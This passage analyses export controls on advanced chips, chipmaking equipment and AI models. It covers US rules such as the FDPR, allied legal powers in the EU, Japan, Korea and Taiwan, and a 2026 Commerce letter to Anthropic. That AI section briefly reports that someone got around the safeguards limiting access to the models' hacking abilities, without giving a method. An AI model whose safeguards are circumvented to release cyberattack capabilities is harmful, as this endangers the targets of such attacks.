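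The restriction on US persons doesn't depend on jurisdiction over any item. ECRA requires Americans to get a licence for activities that "may support" the development or production of nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, and the U.S. Code lets the Secretary tell them, individually or by regulation, which activities count. BIS used that power to announce that supporting advanced chip production in China counts. An American now needs a licence to ship, arrange the shipment of, or service a wholly foreign tool for an advanced Chinese fab. Foreign engineers can do the same work without one, and since 2023 Americans employed by companies from many allied countries can too.

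This restriction has a weaker legal basis than the others because it rests on BIS's judgement that chipmaking could involve support for weapons programmes. ECRA also requires the Secretary to refuse a licence when the activity would make a material contribution to one of these weapons. BIS can review some foreign-owned fabs case by case only because it has not claimed that chipmaking always makes such a contribution.

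### When a foreign machine counts as American

BIS has two main ways to claim jurisdiction over goods made abroad. Under the first, the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item going to China is subject to the EAR if more than 25% of its value comes from American parts, software or technology that would themselves need a licence for China. This gives manufacturers a reason to buy fewer American parts to stay under the limit, which is one of the incentives that worry Wolf.

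Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), a machine or chip with no American parts can be subject to the EAR because of how it was made. The rule applies if the product comes directly from certain American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant that does, or whose major components do. The product must also be going to a destination the rule names. Congress used the same structure in a 2024 law on exports to Iran, which is now in the U.S. Code. TSMC makes chips in Taiwan with American machines, so a sufficiently powerful chip from its fabs can need an American licence even if it has never been in the United States.

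BIS has written several versions of the FDPR, each covering different products and destinations. The 2020 version covered goods for Huawei. The October 2022 rule added versions for advanced chips and supercomputers, and in December 2024 BIS added more for chipmaking equipment, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) notes. The December 2024 versions apply to foreign tools that contain "any amount of U.S.-origin integrated circuits". CSIS points out that chips made with American machines count, which covers effectively every chip in the world. Every modern chipmaking tool has chips in its controllers, so this test excludes almost none of the named tools going to the named destinations.

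BIS applied one of the December 2024 versions of the rule to advanced equipment bound for any buyer in China, and another to a wider range of equipment bound for 16 Chinese entities that it marked on the Entity List. It also waived the licence requirement for tools shipped from about thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, for reasons that were more diplomatic than legal.

### One etching tool, test by test

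Suppose a Malaysian company builds an etching tool that is on no multilateral list. It wants to sell the tool for $5 million to a Chinese-owned fab that makes 7-nanometre chips, and would ship it from Penang. Malaysia is not among the exempt countries. The company's lawyers would work through these tests.

1. **Origin and location.** The company built the tool in Malaysia, and the tool won't pass through the United States. It is not subject to the EAR on this ground.
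2. **De minimis.** The tool contains $750,000 of American parts that would need a licence for China. That is 15% of its value, below the 25% limit. At $1.5 million, or 30%, the tool would be subject to the EAR, and the end-use rule would require a licence because the seller knows what the fab makes.
3. **The FDPR for advanced equipment.** The American list has its own entries for advanced etching tools. If the tool matches one, a single chip on its control board brings it under US jurisdiction, and BIS will presume that it should refuse the licence. The same tool shipped from Japan wouldn't need an American licence under this rule.
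4. **The FDPR for marked buyers.** Now suppose that the tool falls just short of the American thresholds. If the buyer is one of the 16 marked entities, the chip is again enough, because this version also covers more ordinary equipment.
5. **The rest of the Entity List.** If the buyer is on the list without a mark of this kind, the listing doesn't affect the sale. It restricts only items subject to the EAR, and this tool still isn't one.
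6. **End use.** The fab makes 7-nanometre chips, which is exactly what the end-use rule is about. But that rule also requires an item subject to the EAR, so the tool escapes again.
7. **US persons.** An American who arranges the shipment or installs the tool needs a licence, even though the tool doesn't. The Malaysian company can send a Malaysian engineer. If the toolmaker were South Korean, its American employees could generally do the work as well.
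8. **A letter.** BIS could write to the company, but a letter imposes a licence requirement on items subject to the EAR or on the activities of US persons, and this sale would involve neither.

So the Malaysian company can lawfully sell a slightly less advanced tool to an unmarked fab, using its own staff. BIS could close that gap in a day by marking the buyer or lowering the threshold, but it would first have to know about the sale, and a company that needs no licence has no reason to report it.

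### Is an AI model an item?

All these tests depend on someone sending an item to someone else, which makes them awkward to apply to a trained AI model. The model's weights are a file that a thief or an employee could copy, but customers normally don't receive the file. They send questions over the internet to the developer's computers and get answers back.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the control list for the first time, as entry 4E091, which classed them as technology in the computer category. According to JD Supra, the entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations and required a licence worldwide. King & Spalding reports that BIS added another FDPR for weights that developers produced abroad with chips made using American technology, but left out smaller models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Excluding open-weight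 models made some sense, since controlling a file already on thousands of computers would achieve little. But it also meant that a developer could put a model beyond the control by publishing it.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the entry for closed weights in November 2026. Closed weights are now unlisted again, but BIS can still restrict them by buyer or by letter if they are technology subject to the EAR.

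The government had already gone further in a letter of 12 June 2026. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Someone had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that kept users from the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos requirement on 26 June and withdrew all the controls a few days later.

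Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been controlling. The weights are the easiest to call an item, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. The model's answers could also be controlled technology, because the EAR's definition covers information needed to develop or use another controlled item. Working code for a cyberattack might qualify. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter named no such item, and most chatbot answers have nothing to do with one.

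The letter treated access itself as a "release" of the model. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to a model with receiving a compiled program. Showing a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code can count as an export, but giving that person the compiled version does not, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source from it. Commerce could answer that access gradually gives the capability away, because rivals can train their own models on millions of a model's answers, a technique called distillation. The comparison with compiled code makes that argument hard to win under the present regulations.

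The essay is less convincing when it suggests that Anthropic might escape the controls because its software was widely disseminated. The EAR exempt published software that people can pass on without restriction, and a model on a company's own servers doesn't meet that description. Overall, Commerce has good authority over the transfer of closed weights and a weak claim over ordinary use of a model. Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the letter was public, called the legal framework plausible, at least on its face. The House evidently doubted that existing law covers remote use, since in January 2026 it passed a bill that would explicitly give BIS power over it.

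### Delegated power, the courts and predictability

Critics object that ECRA gives BIS too much power. The FDPR is a good example, because Congress gave the executive power over items subject to US jurisdiction, and BIS then decided that one chip was enough to create jurisdiction. Defenders can point to the 2024 Iran law, in which Congress adopted the FDPR's structure. Critics could reply that Congress would not have needed to legislate if BIS already had the power, and Mayer Brown reads the bill on remote access that way. But the Iran law makes the control mandatory, and it can make sense for Congress to require what an agency was already allowed to do. The law is better evidence that Congress accepts the FDPR in general than that it accepts the one-chip version, which BIS issued more than seven months later.

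The June letter raises a narrower question, whether Congress delegated the power Commerce used. Commerce relied partly on ECRA's clause for interim controls on emerging technologies, which lets it inform a person that an export needs a licence. Under the U.S. Code, that clause applies to technology "identified pursuant to" a process with public comment, and Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* describes the process as interagency. Yet Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce can argue that an interim control is pointless if a lengthy process must come first. Commerce also cited a separate EAR provision on military intelligence users, but that provision concerns named countries, and the letter applied to Canadians too.

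A court might never decide who is right. The objection that export controls escape judicial review is decades old. The National Academies observed that the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export control statute to exempt Commerce's actions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The exemption lapsed with the 1979 act, and the D.C. Circuit found in 2010 that companies could sue under the APA. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) restored the exemption, so companies lost that protection when Congress replaced the emergency powers with a proper statute. The 1979 act's section on administrative procedure and judicial review had at least declared that the public should have a meaningful chance to comment where practicable, and ECRA's procedural section has no equivalent.

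A company can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its statute. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce lacked the authority. It also argued that Fable is "informational material", which IEEPA protects from embargoes. A Harvard Law Review essay treats the EAR as lacking that protection, but ECRA forbids BIS to control items that IEEPA's exemptions protect, so the argument deserves more attention than the essay gives it. Commerce withdrew the letter within days of the suit, so the government can now argue that there is nothing left to decide, and it may be able to avoid judgment on other letters by withdrawing them quickly.

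The reliance of export controls on secret intelligence and foreign policy judgements is a reason for judges to defer to the government, but a poor reason to exclude them. Defenders of limited review usually argue that judges are badly placed to second-guess such material. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own regulation, *Judicial review of agency action*, already lets the government show classified material to a judge without showing it to the other side.

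Companies also complain that they can't tell what the law requires. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after BIS said it wouldn't enforce it, and Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance. With the Anthropic letter, users in allied countries had no warning. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging a model's risks and the lack of remedies milder than a shutdown.

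BIS has a good reason to act quickly. The Congressional Research Service observes that BIS takes time to develop controls, and that Chinese firms which see one coming may be able to stockpile chips and equipment. A comment period for every rule would give them months of notice. This justifies imposing a control suddenly, but not keeping its criteria secret afterwards. The EAR already have a temporary list category, 0Y521, for items that BIS needs to control before it has a permanent entry ready. Mayer Brown suggests using it for AI models, with published technical parameters. BIS could still act quickly, and other developers would know whether their own models were likely to be next.

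## How allied governments can control items outside the multilateral lists

Most American allies start from the lists that members of the four export control regimes agree on. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the regime that covers chips and chipmaking tools. An ally needs a separate legal basis to require an export license for a tool that Wassenaar doesn't list. Most allies already had the legal authority to add goods to a list, but few have it for the other kinds of control.

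### Why Wassenaar could not list these items

Wassenaar's members add items only by consensus, normally once a year. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, estimate that a new entry can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Nvidia needed less than a year to modify its chips for China after the October 2022 rules.

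Russia's membership makes agreement harder still. Wolf dates the breakdown to 2021, when Russia and some other members began to block new entries. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* adds that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Wassenaar's members still reach some decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the EU's latest list update included decisions they made in 2025.

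Neither Russia nor China belongs to the Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological weapons. According to Wolf, it is the only one of the four regimes to have made material changes to its controls in recent years, for example on peptide synthesisers and novichok nerve agents. That supports his view that like-minded countries can keep a list up to date. But the group's members also agree about its purpose, and it still can't list biotechnology that has no link to weapons, such as the DNA sequencers used in human rights abuses.

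Wassenaar would have had a similar problem with the October 2022 controls even without Russia. Its founding document rules out targeting any state, so members can list a machine for what it does, but not only for exports to China. A listing also doesn't block a sale by itself. EUV lithography machines were already on the list in 2019, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to ship one to China, but the Dutch government still had to decide to withhold it.

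Some members get around the veto with an approach officials call "Wassenaar minus one". Their experts discuss a proposed entry at Wassenaar's technical meetings as usual. If Russia blocks it, the countries that support it each add it to their national lists. France published such additions in February 2024, covering quantum computers and equipment for making and testing advanced electronic components, according to National Law Review. Britain, Spain and Japan took similar steps that spring. The new entries included metal 3D printers, scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips, and technology for producing advanced chips.

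The national lists don't match exactly, which makes compliance harder for companies that export from several countries. Wolf still considers the approach a success, and he thinks the new controls fall within Wassenaar's original mandate because members would probably have agreed to them in earlier years. The approach therefore lets governments get around a veto on items that most members consider sensitive regardless of the buyer, but it doesn't commit any government to a policy of holding back Chinese chipmaking.

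### Articles 9 and 10 of the EU regulation

The EU's dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821 (reproduced in Respectus' *EU*, 2024), requires a licence to export anything on a common list, Annex I. The European Commission can amend the list, but Article 17 ties its amendments to commitments that member states "have accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes and export control arrangements". National governments issue the licences, so a government could approve every application it received for a listed item, as Allen and Goldston point out.

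Article 9 lets a single member state prohibit exports of an unlisted dual-use item or require a license for them. It may do so to protect human rights or "for reasons of public security", which can include preventing terrorism. The government has to notify the Commission and the other member states without delay and give its precise reasons, but it doesn't need their approval.

The regulation doesn't define public security, which leaves governments a lot of room. In October 2020 the Dutch defence ministry concluded in an internal memo that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO country more likely to have to defend itself against advanced weapons. A government can make that argument under Article 9 without naming a particular weapon, but it would struggle to use the article just to keep Chinese AI companies behind European ones.

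Article 10 can extend one country's national controls to exporters in neighbouring countries. If a tool is on the Dutch national list but not the German one, the German authorities can require a licence for it by informing a German exporter that the tool may be intended for uses that threaten public security or human rights. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) describes national controls as "transmissible" for this reason. The German company needs a licence under Article 10 only if the authorities inform it. Governments couldn't use the article until the Commission first published a compilation of national lists on 20 October 2023, according to the University of Liège (2023).

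A company might instead move a Dutch-listed tool to Belgium and export it from there. Article 11 allows a member state to require a licence for such a transfer when the exporter or the authorities know that the item will leave the EU without further processing. According to National Law Review, eleven member states have imposed a requirement on transfers within the EU.

### How the EU got round the veto in 2025

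In January 2024 the Commission published a white paper that proposed using Article 17 to add items that some regime members had blocked and others supported. The member states took up the idea, and on 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025).

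That wording appears meant to fit Article 17, which refers to commitments that countries accept as members of a regime but doesn't expressly require every other member to accept them too. On this reading, EU countries can make a commitment as Wassenaar members even if Russia refuses to join them, and the Commission can then add the item to the common list.

The Commission adopted the new Annex I on 8 September 2025. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had two months to object, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The list took effect on 15 November. The additions that go beyond the regimes' lists, which Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* calls the "500-series", cover quantum technology, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and several other fields.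 Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025) describes the whole update as one of the most substantial in recent years.

The Commission announced another update on 14 September 2026. The update added equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine projects onto a wafer, and machines that clean wafers one at a time. It also added some advanced computing chips and the electronic assemblies that contain them, so the common list now covers chips as well as the tools for making them.

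This changes what the EU can do, but it depends on the member states agreeing. In 2025 all of them did, an approach that in effect replaced Russia's veto with one for each EU government. The common list came 21 months after France's national additions, and it applies to exports generally, with no special rule for China.

### The Netherlands and Germany

The Dutch government uses Article 9 through its Strategic Goods Decree of 2008. In June 2023 it issued the Regulation on Advanced Production Equipment for Semiconductors, which required licences for advanced DUV lithography machines and other tools that were on no multilateral list. It extended the controls to less advanced DUV machines on 7 September 2024, and to measurement and testing equipment and software for optimising chip production on 1 April 2025.

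None of these measures mentions China. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said in April 2023 that Dutch export control policy was "country-neutral" and that officials judged each application on the product, its use, the buyer and the destination. Officials can therefore approve a machine for Taiwan and refuse the same machine for Shanghai, even though the rule names neither place. This makes the control less openly hostile to China but makes it harder for a company to predict whether it will get a licence.

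Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act has a broader test, allowing restrictions to guarantee the country's "essential security interests", to prevent "disturbances to German foreign relations", or to protect public order or security. German controls on dual-use goods also have to be compatible with the EU regulation. On 17 July 2024 the government used its Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance to add wafer inspection equipment, dry etching tools and other items to its national list. Allen and Goldston counted 20 dual-use items on that list that were not in any multilateral agreement.

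German officials said the additions to the national list were meant to align Germany with American controls. They also said they could target a single country only through sanctions, and that EU members and other allies were effectively exempt from the list. Germany has been more cautious about components. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked Germany to stop shipments of Carl Zeiss optical parts to China, and that the German government was reluctant. ASML uses Zeiss optics in its EUV machines.

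### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan relies on its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 25 requires a licence to transfer specified technologies to foreigners, and Article 48 requires one to export specified goods. The government can add an item without a regime's agreement if exporting it "is deemed to obstruct the maintenance of international peace and security". Unlike the test in Article 9 of the EU regulation, this one can be met without a threat to Japan itself.

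Much of Japan's export control system dates from 1987, when American intelligence discovered that the Toshiba Machine Company had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for submarine propellers. The sale violated COCOM's Cold War export controls, and Japan strengthened its law under pressure from its allies.

In March 2023 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry cited the peace and security test when it announced licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, which took effect in July. The minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". In September 2024 the ministry extended the controls to scanning electron microscopes and technology for gate-all-around transistors, a newer design in which the part that controls the current surrounds the channel that the current flows through. In January 2025 it announced controls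 on 21 more items, including more chipmaking tools.

South Korea lacked the legal power to control items outside the multilateral lists. Article 19 of its Foreign Trade Act let the trade ministry control goods only "in accordance with international export control regimes", which meant the lists that the four regimes had adopted by consensus. An amendment of 21 August 2024 added "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". The government may now be able to control items that only a smaller group of countries has agreed on, such as the Wassenaar-minus-one items. By March 2025 it had not used this power for advanced chip technology.

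South Korea restricts transfers of chip technology under a separate industrial law, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. Companies need approval to export any of 76 national core technologies. According to the American chip industry's trade association, Seoul has often used the act to stop transfers to mainland China that could hurt Korean companies' competitiveness, even when it saw no direct link to weapons. South Korea is therefore willing to keep some technology from China, but as much to protect Samsung and SK Hynix as for military security.

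Taiwan belongs to none of the four regimes, but it copies their lists into its own. Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act lets the government require licenses for "strategic high-tech commodities" to protect national security and meet international commitments. Taiwan treats China as a restricted destination for twelve categories of wafer fabrication equipment, a partial exception to the allied practice of writing country-neutral rules. Its main dual-use list follows the EU's, so items the EU adds can carry over when Taiwan updates its own.

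Taiwan also has an entity list. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, and Taiwanese exporters now need government permission to ship strategic goods to either company. In March 2025, Allen and Goldston had found no allied government that publicly imposed this kind of control on Chinese AI or chip companies.

### Who can control what

The table shows which controls each government has for purposes other than weapons, including ordinary military end uses. It follows Allen and Goldston's March 2025 survey and gives dates for later changes.

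| Government | Lists of goods | End use | End user | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, for advanced chipmaking | Yes, the Entity List | Yes, using a power over weapons-related support |
| European Union | Yes, since November 2025, for items member states agree on | Only for cyber-surveillance goods | No, except through sanctions | No |
| Netherlands | Yes, chipmaking tools since 2023 | As for the EU | No, except through sanctions | No |
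| Germany | Yes, chipmaking tools since July 2024 | As for the EU | No, except through sanctions | No |
| Japan | Yes, chipmaking tools since 2023 | No | No; its list covers weapons-related and certain military users | No |
| South Korea | Power since August 2024, unused for chipmaking tools by March 2025 | No | No; its list follows UN sanctions | Not under export control law; a separate law protects core technologies |
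| Taiwan | Yes, including twelve categories of tools for China | No | Yes, with Huawei and SMIC listed since June 2025 | Not under export control law; other laws restrict work for Chinese chipmakers |

The cyber-surveillance exception in Article 5 of the EU regulation lets authorities require a licence for unlisted surveillance equipment that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. It is an end-use control with a non-traditional aim, but it doesn't help with chips. Allen and Goldston described the exception as untested.

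Taiwan also has restrictions in other laws that the table does not show. It has limited Taiwanese chipmakers' investment in China since 2002, and since 2022 it has required people who work on certain national core technologies to go through a review before travelling there. In August 2024, an institute funded by the Taiwanese government found that these rules still have gaps. The Chinese company Bitmain had got help with AI chips from Taiwanese engineers who worked remotely, without moving them to China.

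### What a list alone misses

Japan's dispute with South Korea shows how companies can legally get round a control on goods. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export fluorinated polyimide, hydrogen fluoride and related chemicals to South Korea, whose chip and display makers depended on them. It also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners.

According to a February 2023 World Bank analysis cited by Allen and Goldston, Japanese companies then moved production of the controlled chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea. Korean customers could buy the chemicals from these subsidiaries without a Japanese export licence because they were not exported from Japan. This was legal but defeated the purpose of the control.

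An equivalent of the US Foreign Direct Product Rule would have helped to close that gap, but no ally has a meaningful one. With such a rule, Japan could have claimed jurisdiction over chemicals made abroad with specified Japanese technology, and the Korean subsidiary would have needed a licence from Tokyo. Article 25 does let Japan require a licence for know-how that a company sends abroad to set up a plant. This could make relocation harder, but Japan can't use it to recover knowledge that a subsidiary already has.

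The case is a better guide to materials, components and simpler machines than to EUV lithography. Relocation is a bigger risk for those products because a chemical company can open another plant more easily than ASML can reproduce its supplier network in a new country. South Korea was also a friendly country where Japanese companies already had subsidiaries, while a company that moved controlled production to China might face much more pressure from its home government.

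Unlisted goods are a more immediate problem. Suppose a Dutch company sells vacuum pumps to Naura, the Chinese toolmaker, which will build them into etching machines for an advanced fab. The pumps are on neither Annex I nor the Dutch list. An American supplier would need a licence because Naura is on the Entity List. The Dutch company would need one only if the sale fell under Article 4, the EU's main control on unlisted items.

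Article 4 covers weapons of mass destruction, components for illegally exported military goods, and military uses in countries under an arms embargo. The pumps don't obviously fit any of these. The regulation recognises embargoes imposed by an EU Council decision or common position, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN resolution. The EU's arms embargo on China comes from a 1989 political declaration by European leaders, so it is doubtful that it counts. Even if it does, officials would have to connect the pumps to military goods, and a link to advanced chips in general would not be enough.

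The same company could probably send an engineer to install the pumps. Article 8 lets governments control technical assistance, but only for the same weapons-related and military uses as Article 4. Wolf had warned in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to provide goods and services that their American competitors couldn't.

### Missing powers or missing will

Wolf argued in May 2024 that the allies needed substantially more legal authority for all four kinds of control. Allen and Goldston concluded ten months later that missing authority only partly explained why the allies did less than the United States, and that political will and enforcement capacity also mattered. Missing authority is the obstacle for some of the controls, while political will or enforcement capacity is the obstacle for others.

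For lists, Allen and Goldston have the better argument. Japan used a 1949 act to control its 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands used Article 9 without a new EU law. Stronger evidence has since come from the EU. The Commission had said that the EU "does not have the necessary legal provisions" for uniform controls at EU level, but by November 2025 it had put the 500-series on the common list, using Article 17 of the regulation as it had stood since 2021. Allied officials also told Allen and Goldston that, after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing laws to impose restrictions they had thought would need new ones.

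South Korea is the exception that supports Wolf's argument, because its law limited its controls to items on the regimes' lists until August 2024. But seven months after gaining the power to go further, it had not imposed controls on advanced chip technology. Japan took four months to go from announcing its controls to enforcing them. South Korea's delay is only modest evidence of reluctance, because it had to build a new policy and may have needed more than seven months.

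Wolf's case is much stronger for end-user controls. EU countries have no equivalent of the Entity List, so they have to use sanctions to restrict a named company, which requires every member state to agree. The Dutch government, for example, could not simply add SMIC to a list of its own, as the US has done. Taiwan, by contrast, had such a list and put Chinese chip companies on it.

Services are the hardest to control. Allen and Goldston argue that EU countries could already restrict their citizens' support for advanced Chinese fabs, and that their refusal to treat this work as weapons-related is a political choice. They are partly right, because Article 4 covers items that "are or may be intended" even partly for a weapons programme. But a government would still have to claim, as BIS did in 2022, that servicing a commercial chip factory may help to build nuclear weapons. A European exporter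 could challenge that claim in court, so a new law that explicitly covered advanced chipmaking would be safer than a strained reading of the existing one.

Wolf accepts that even perfect legal authority would not be enough. At conferences in allied countries he has heard people say, "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." He wants American officials to involve allied armed forces more, because most allied governments leave export controls largely to their trade and foreign ministries. The United States is unusual in giving its defence department a direct role. A defence ministry is more likely to see a danger in Chinese chipmaking, and the Dutch memo of 2020 suggests that involving one can matter.

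Enforcement also costs money. The United States allocated $222.4 million to BIS for the 2024 fiscal year, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export control office in 2025. An ally that adopted the whole American system without adding staff could end up with many rules it couldn't enforce.

### A new regime or common standards

Wolf proposes an additional export control regime without Russia. Its members would identify items that Russia blocks in the existing regimes, and items that deserve strategic controls, particularly for China and Russia. They would also control technology used for human rights abuses anywhere, and coordinate controls on unlisted goods and services for dangerous uses and buyers. In 2026, Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, suggested a "Tech Control Alliance" built around the Group of Seven (G7) large democracies.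 Its members would have common lists, share licensing data and try to persuade other countries to join.

The G7 is an awkward starting point for coordinating chip controls. It includes the United States, Japan and Germany, but not the Netherlands (home to ASML), South Korea (home to the two largest makers of high-bandwidth memory) or Taiwan (home to TSMC). An arrangement among the main producers would be smaller and more useful. Taiwan would probably need an informal role, as it has with the existing regimes.

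A new regime could have legal value because some allied laws already provide for carrying out such a regime's decisions. South Korea's amended Article 19 refers to equivalent multilateral cooperation, and Article 17 of the EU regulation refers to export control arrangements as well as the non-proliferation regimes. An agreement among the producing countries could therefore give South Korea and the EU a clear basis for adding an item to their control lists. It would help much less with end-user and services controls, for which most allies would still need new laws or new interpretations of existing ones.

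Members of a new regime without Russia would still disagree over China, just as COCOM's members argued despite having a common opponent. Germany or South Korea could block a strategic control that threatened its exporters if the regime required consensus, and reluctant members could ignore its decisions if it didn't. A new body is also less necessary for ordinary items that Russia vetoes, because the EU can now add at least some of them to its own list.

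Wolf also recommends common standards for the legal powers and resources of each ally's export control agencies. This is less ambitious and looks like the better first step. Governments would not have to agree in advance about which Chinese companies to restrict or how far to slow Chinese chipmaking. They would only have to give themselves the power to control unlisted items, buyers and services for security reasons beyond weapons proliferation, so that they could carry out a later agreement without first passing legislation. The EU could consider this now, because the European Commission has opened a consultation, *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, for an overall evaluation of the EU's regulation.

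Even if allied governments had the same powers, each would still decide how to use them. American officials have generally applied a presumption of denial to controlled chip exports to China, while Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not do so for its new equipment controls. Two governments with the same law could list the same machine, and one could still approve a sale that the other would refuse.

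## Allied alignment by agreement and by pressure

American governments have used persuasion, exemption and compulsion to get allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Persuasion means convincing an ally that Chinese chipmaking threatens its own security. Exemption means sparing an ally's companies from American rules if the ally adopts equivalent controls. Compulsion means applying American rules to an ally's companies even if the ally objects. These methods overlap because officials trying to persuade an ally often have a harsher rule in reserve that the ally knows about.

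### Persuasion over EUV in 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but found that the machine's American content fell below the 25% threshold in the de minimis rule. They lobbied the Dutch government instead, and White House officials gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch did not renew the licence. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* dates the end of Dutch EUV licences for China to 2019.

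This was an easy case for persuasion because EUV was already on the Wassenaar list, so the Dutch government only had to withhold a licence, and because no competitor could take the sale. The Dutch defence ministry's memo of October 2020 suggests that at least part of the government came to share the American view of the danger, but the ministry wrote it after the decision, so it can't show what prompted the decision.

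### The understanding of January 2023

The October 2022 controls required much more cooperation from allies. The Biden administration had consulted them beforehand but acted alone at first. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and because the administration wanted to show that it wouldn't ask allies to bear costs that American companies had not already accepted.

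The October rules were a gamble that Dutch and Japanese companies would not replace American suppliers. They listed 11 types of advanced equipment for which China had no foreign substitute. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace them by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese companies had little reason to build competing tools before the rules, because they would have spent billions on research to win a small share of the market. Once American companies could no longer sell these tools to China, a monopoly on sales there might have paid for that research, and the new tools could then have competed with American ones everywhere else.

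The United States therefore wanted the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from filling the gap, known as backfilling, and to withhold their own advanced lithography machines. The two countries had more than 99% of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, so American controls on other tools would not have reduced China's most important foreign dependence. Both governments agreed in late January 2023, and CSIS's sources confirmed that the deal covered both backfilling and lithography.

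Officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding" because some details were still open. None of the three governments published the terms, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. CSIS points out that the Dutch could switch from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without announcing it. This secrecy made the agreement easier to reach, but it also makes it hard for anyone outside the governments to check whether an ally is complying.

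CSIS inferred that the lithography controls would start at immersion machines, the more advanced DUV type, which has water between the lens and the wafer. An American commission on AI and national security had recommended the same threshold in 2021. The Dutch controls of September 2023 covered only the more precise immersion machines, and the government took another year to extend them. Persuasion produced controls, but more slowly and narrowly than Washington wanted.

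### What the delay cost

Japan's controls took effect more than nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after. Chinese companies used the time to buy equipment. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose 72%, from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, when the Japanese rules were about to take effect and the Dutch rules were weeks away.

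This is only a rough measure. Some of the machines were for older chips that none of the three governments was trying to restrict, and Chinese subsidies would probably have raised purchases anyway. But American companies could sell less to advanced Chinese fabs in 2023 than a year earlier, so purchases from other countries may have grown by more than the total did. The comparison also leaves out the other months between the understanding and the Dutch rules.

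Chinese buyers had months of warning, because news of the understanding came out in January, Japan announced its list in March and the Dutch government issued its regulation in June. BIS can impose a control without notice, but three governments with different procedures can hardly do so together unless they keep their plans secret until all are ready. Each machine that arrived in those months can produce chips for years if someone maintains it.

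### The servicing gap

Chipmaking tools need regular calibration, repairs, software updates and spare parts. Under the American rules, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA need a licence to do this work at advanced Chinese fabs, and BIS refuses by default if the fab is Chinese-owned. Dutch and Japanese companies can generally send their engineers, because neither government restricts these services for commercial chipmaking.

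If an advanced Chinese fab has etching machines from Lam and Tokyo Electron and both need repair, Tokyo Electron can send someone to fix its machine, but US controls bar Lam from doing the same. The fab can keep at least part of its production going, and it has good reason to buy its next permitted machine from Tokyo Electron. This difference in servicing rules weakens the US controls and moves business away from US companies.

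Allied governments can close part of the gap with their existing powers. Spare parts are goods, so governments can put them on control lists, limiting the work engineers can do. But engineers can still recalibrate a machine, retrain its operators or diagnose a fault remotely without shipping anything. A fab could train its own technicians and take parts from spare machines, so losing foreign service would probably reduce its output gradually.

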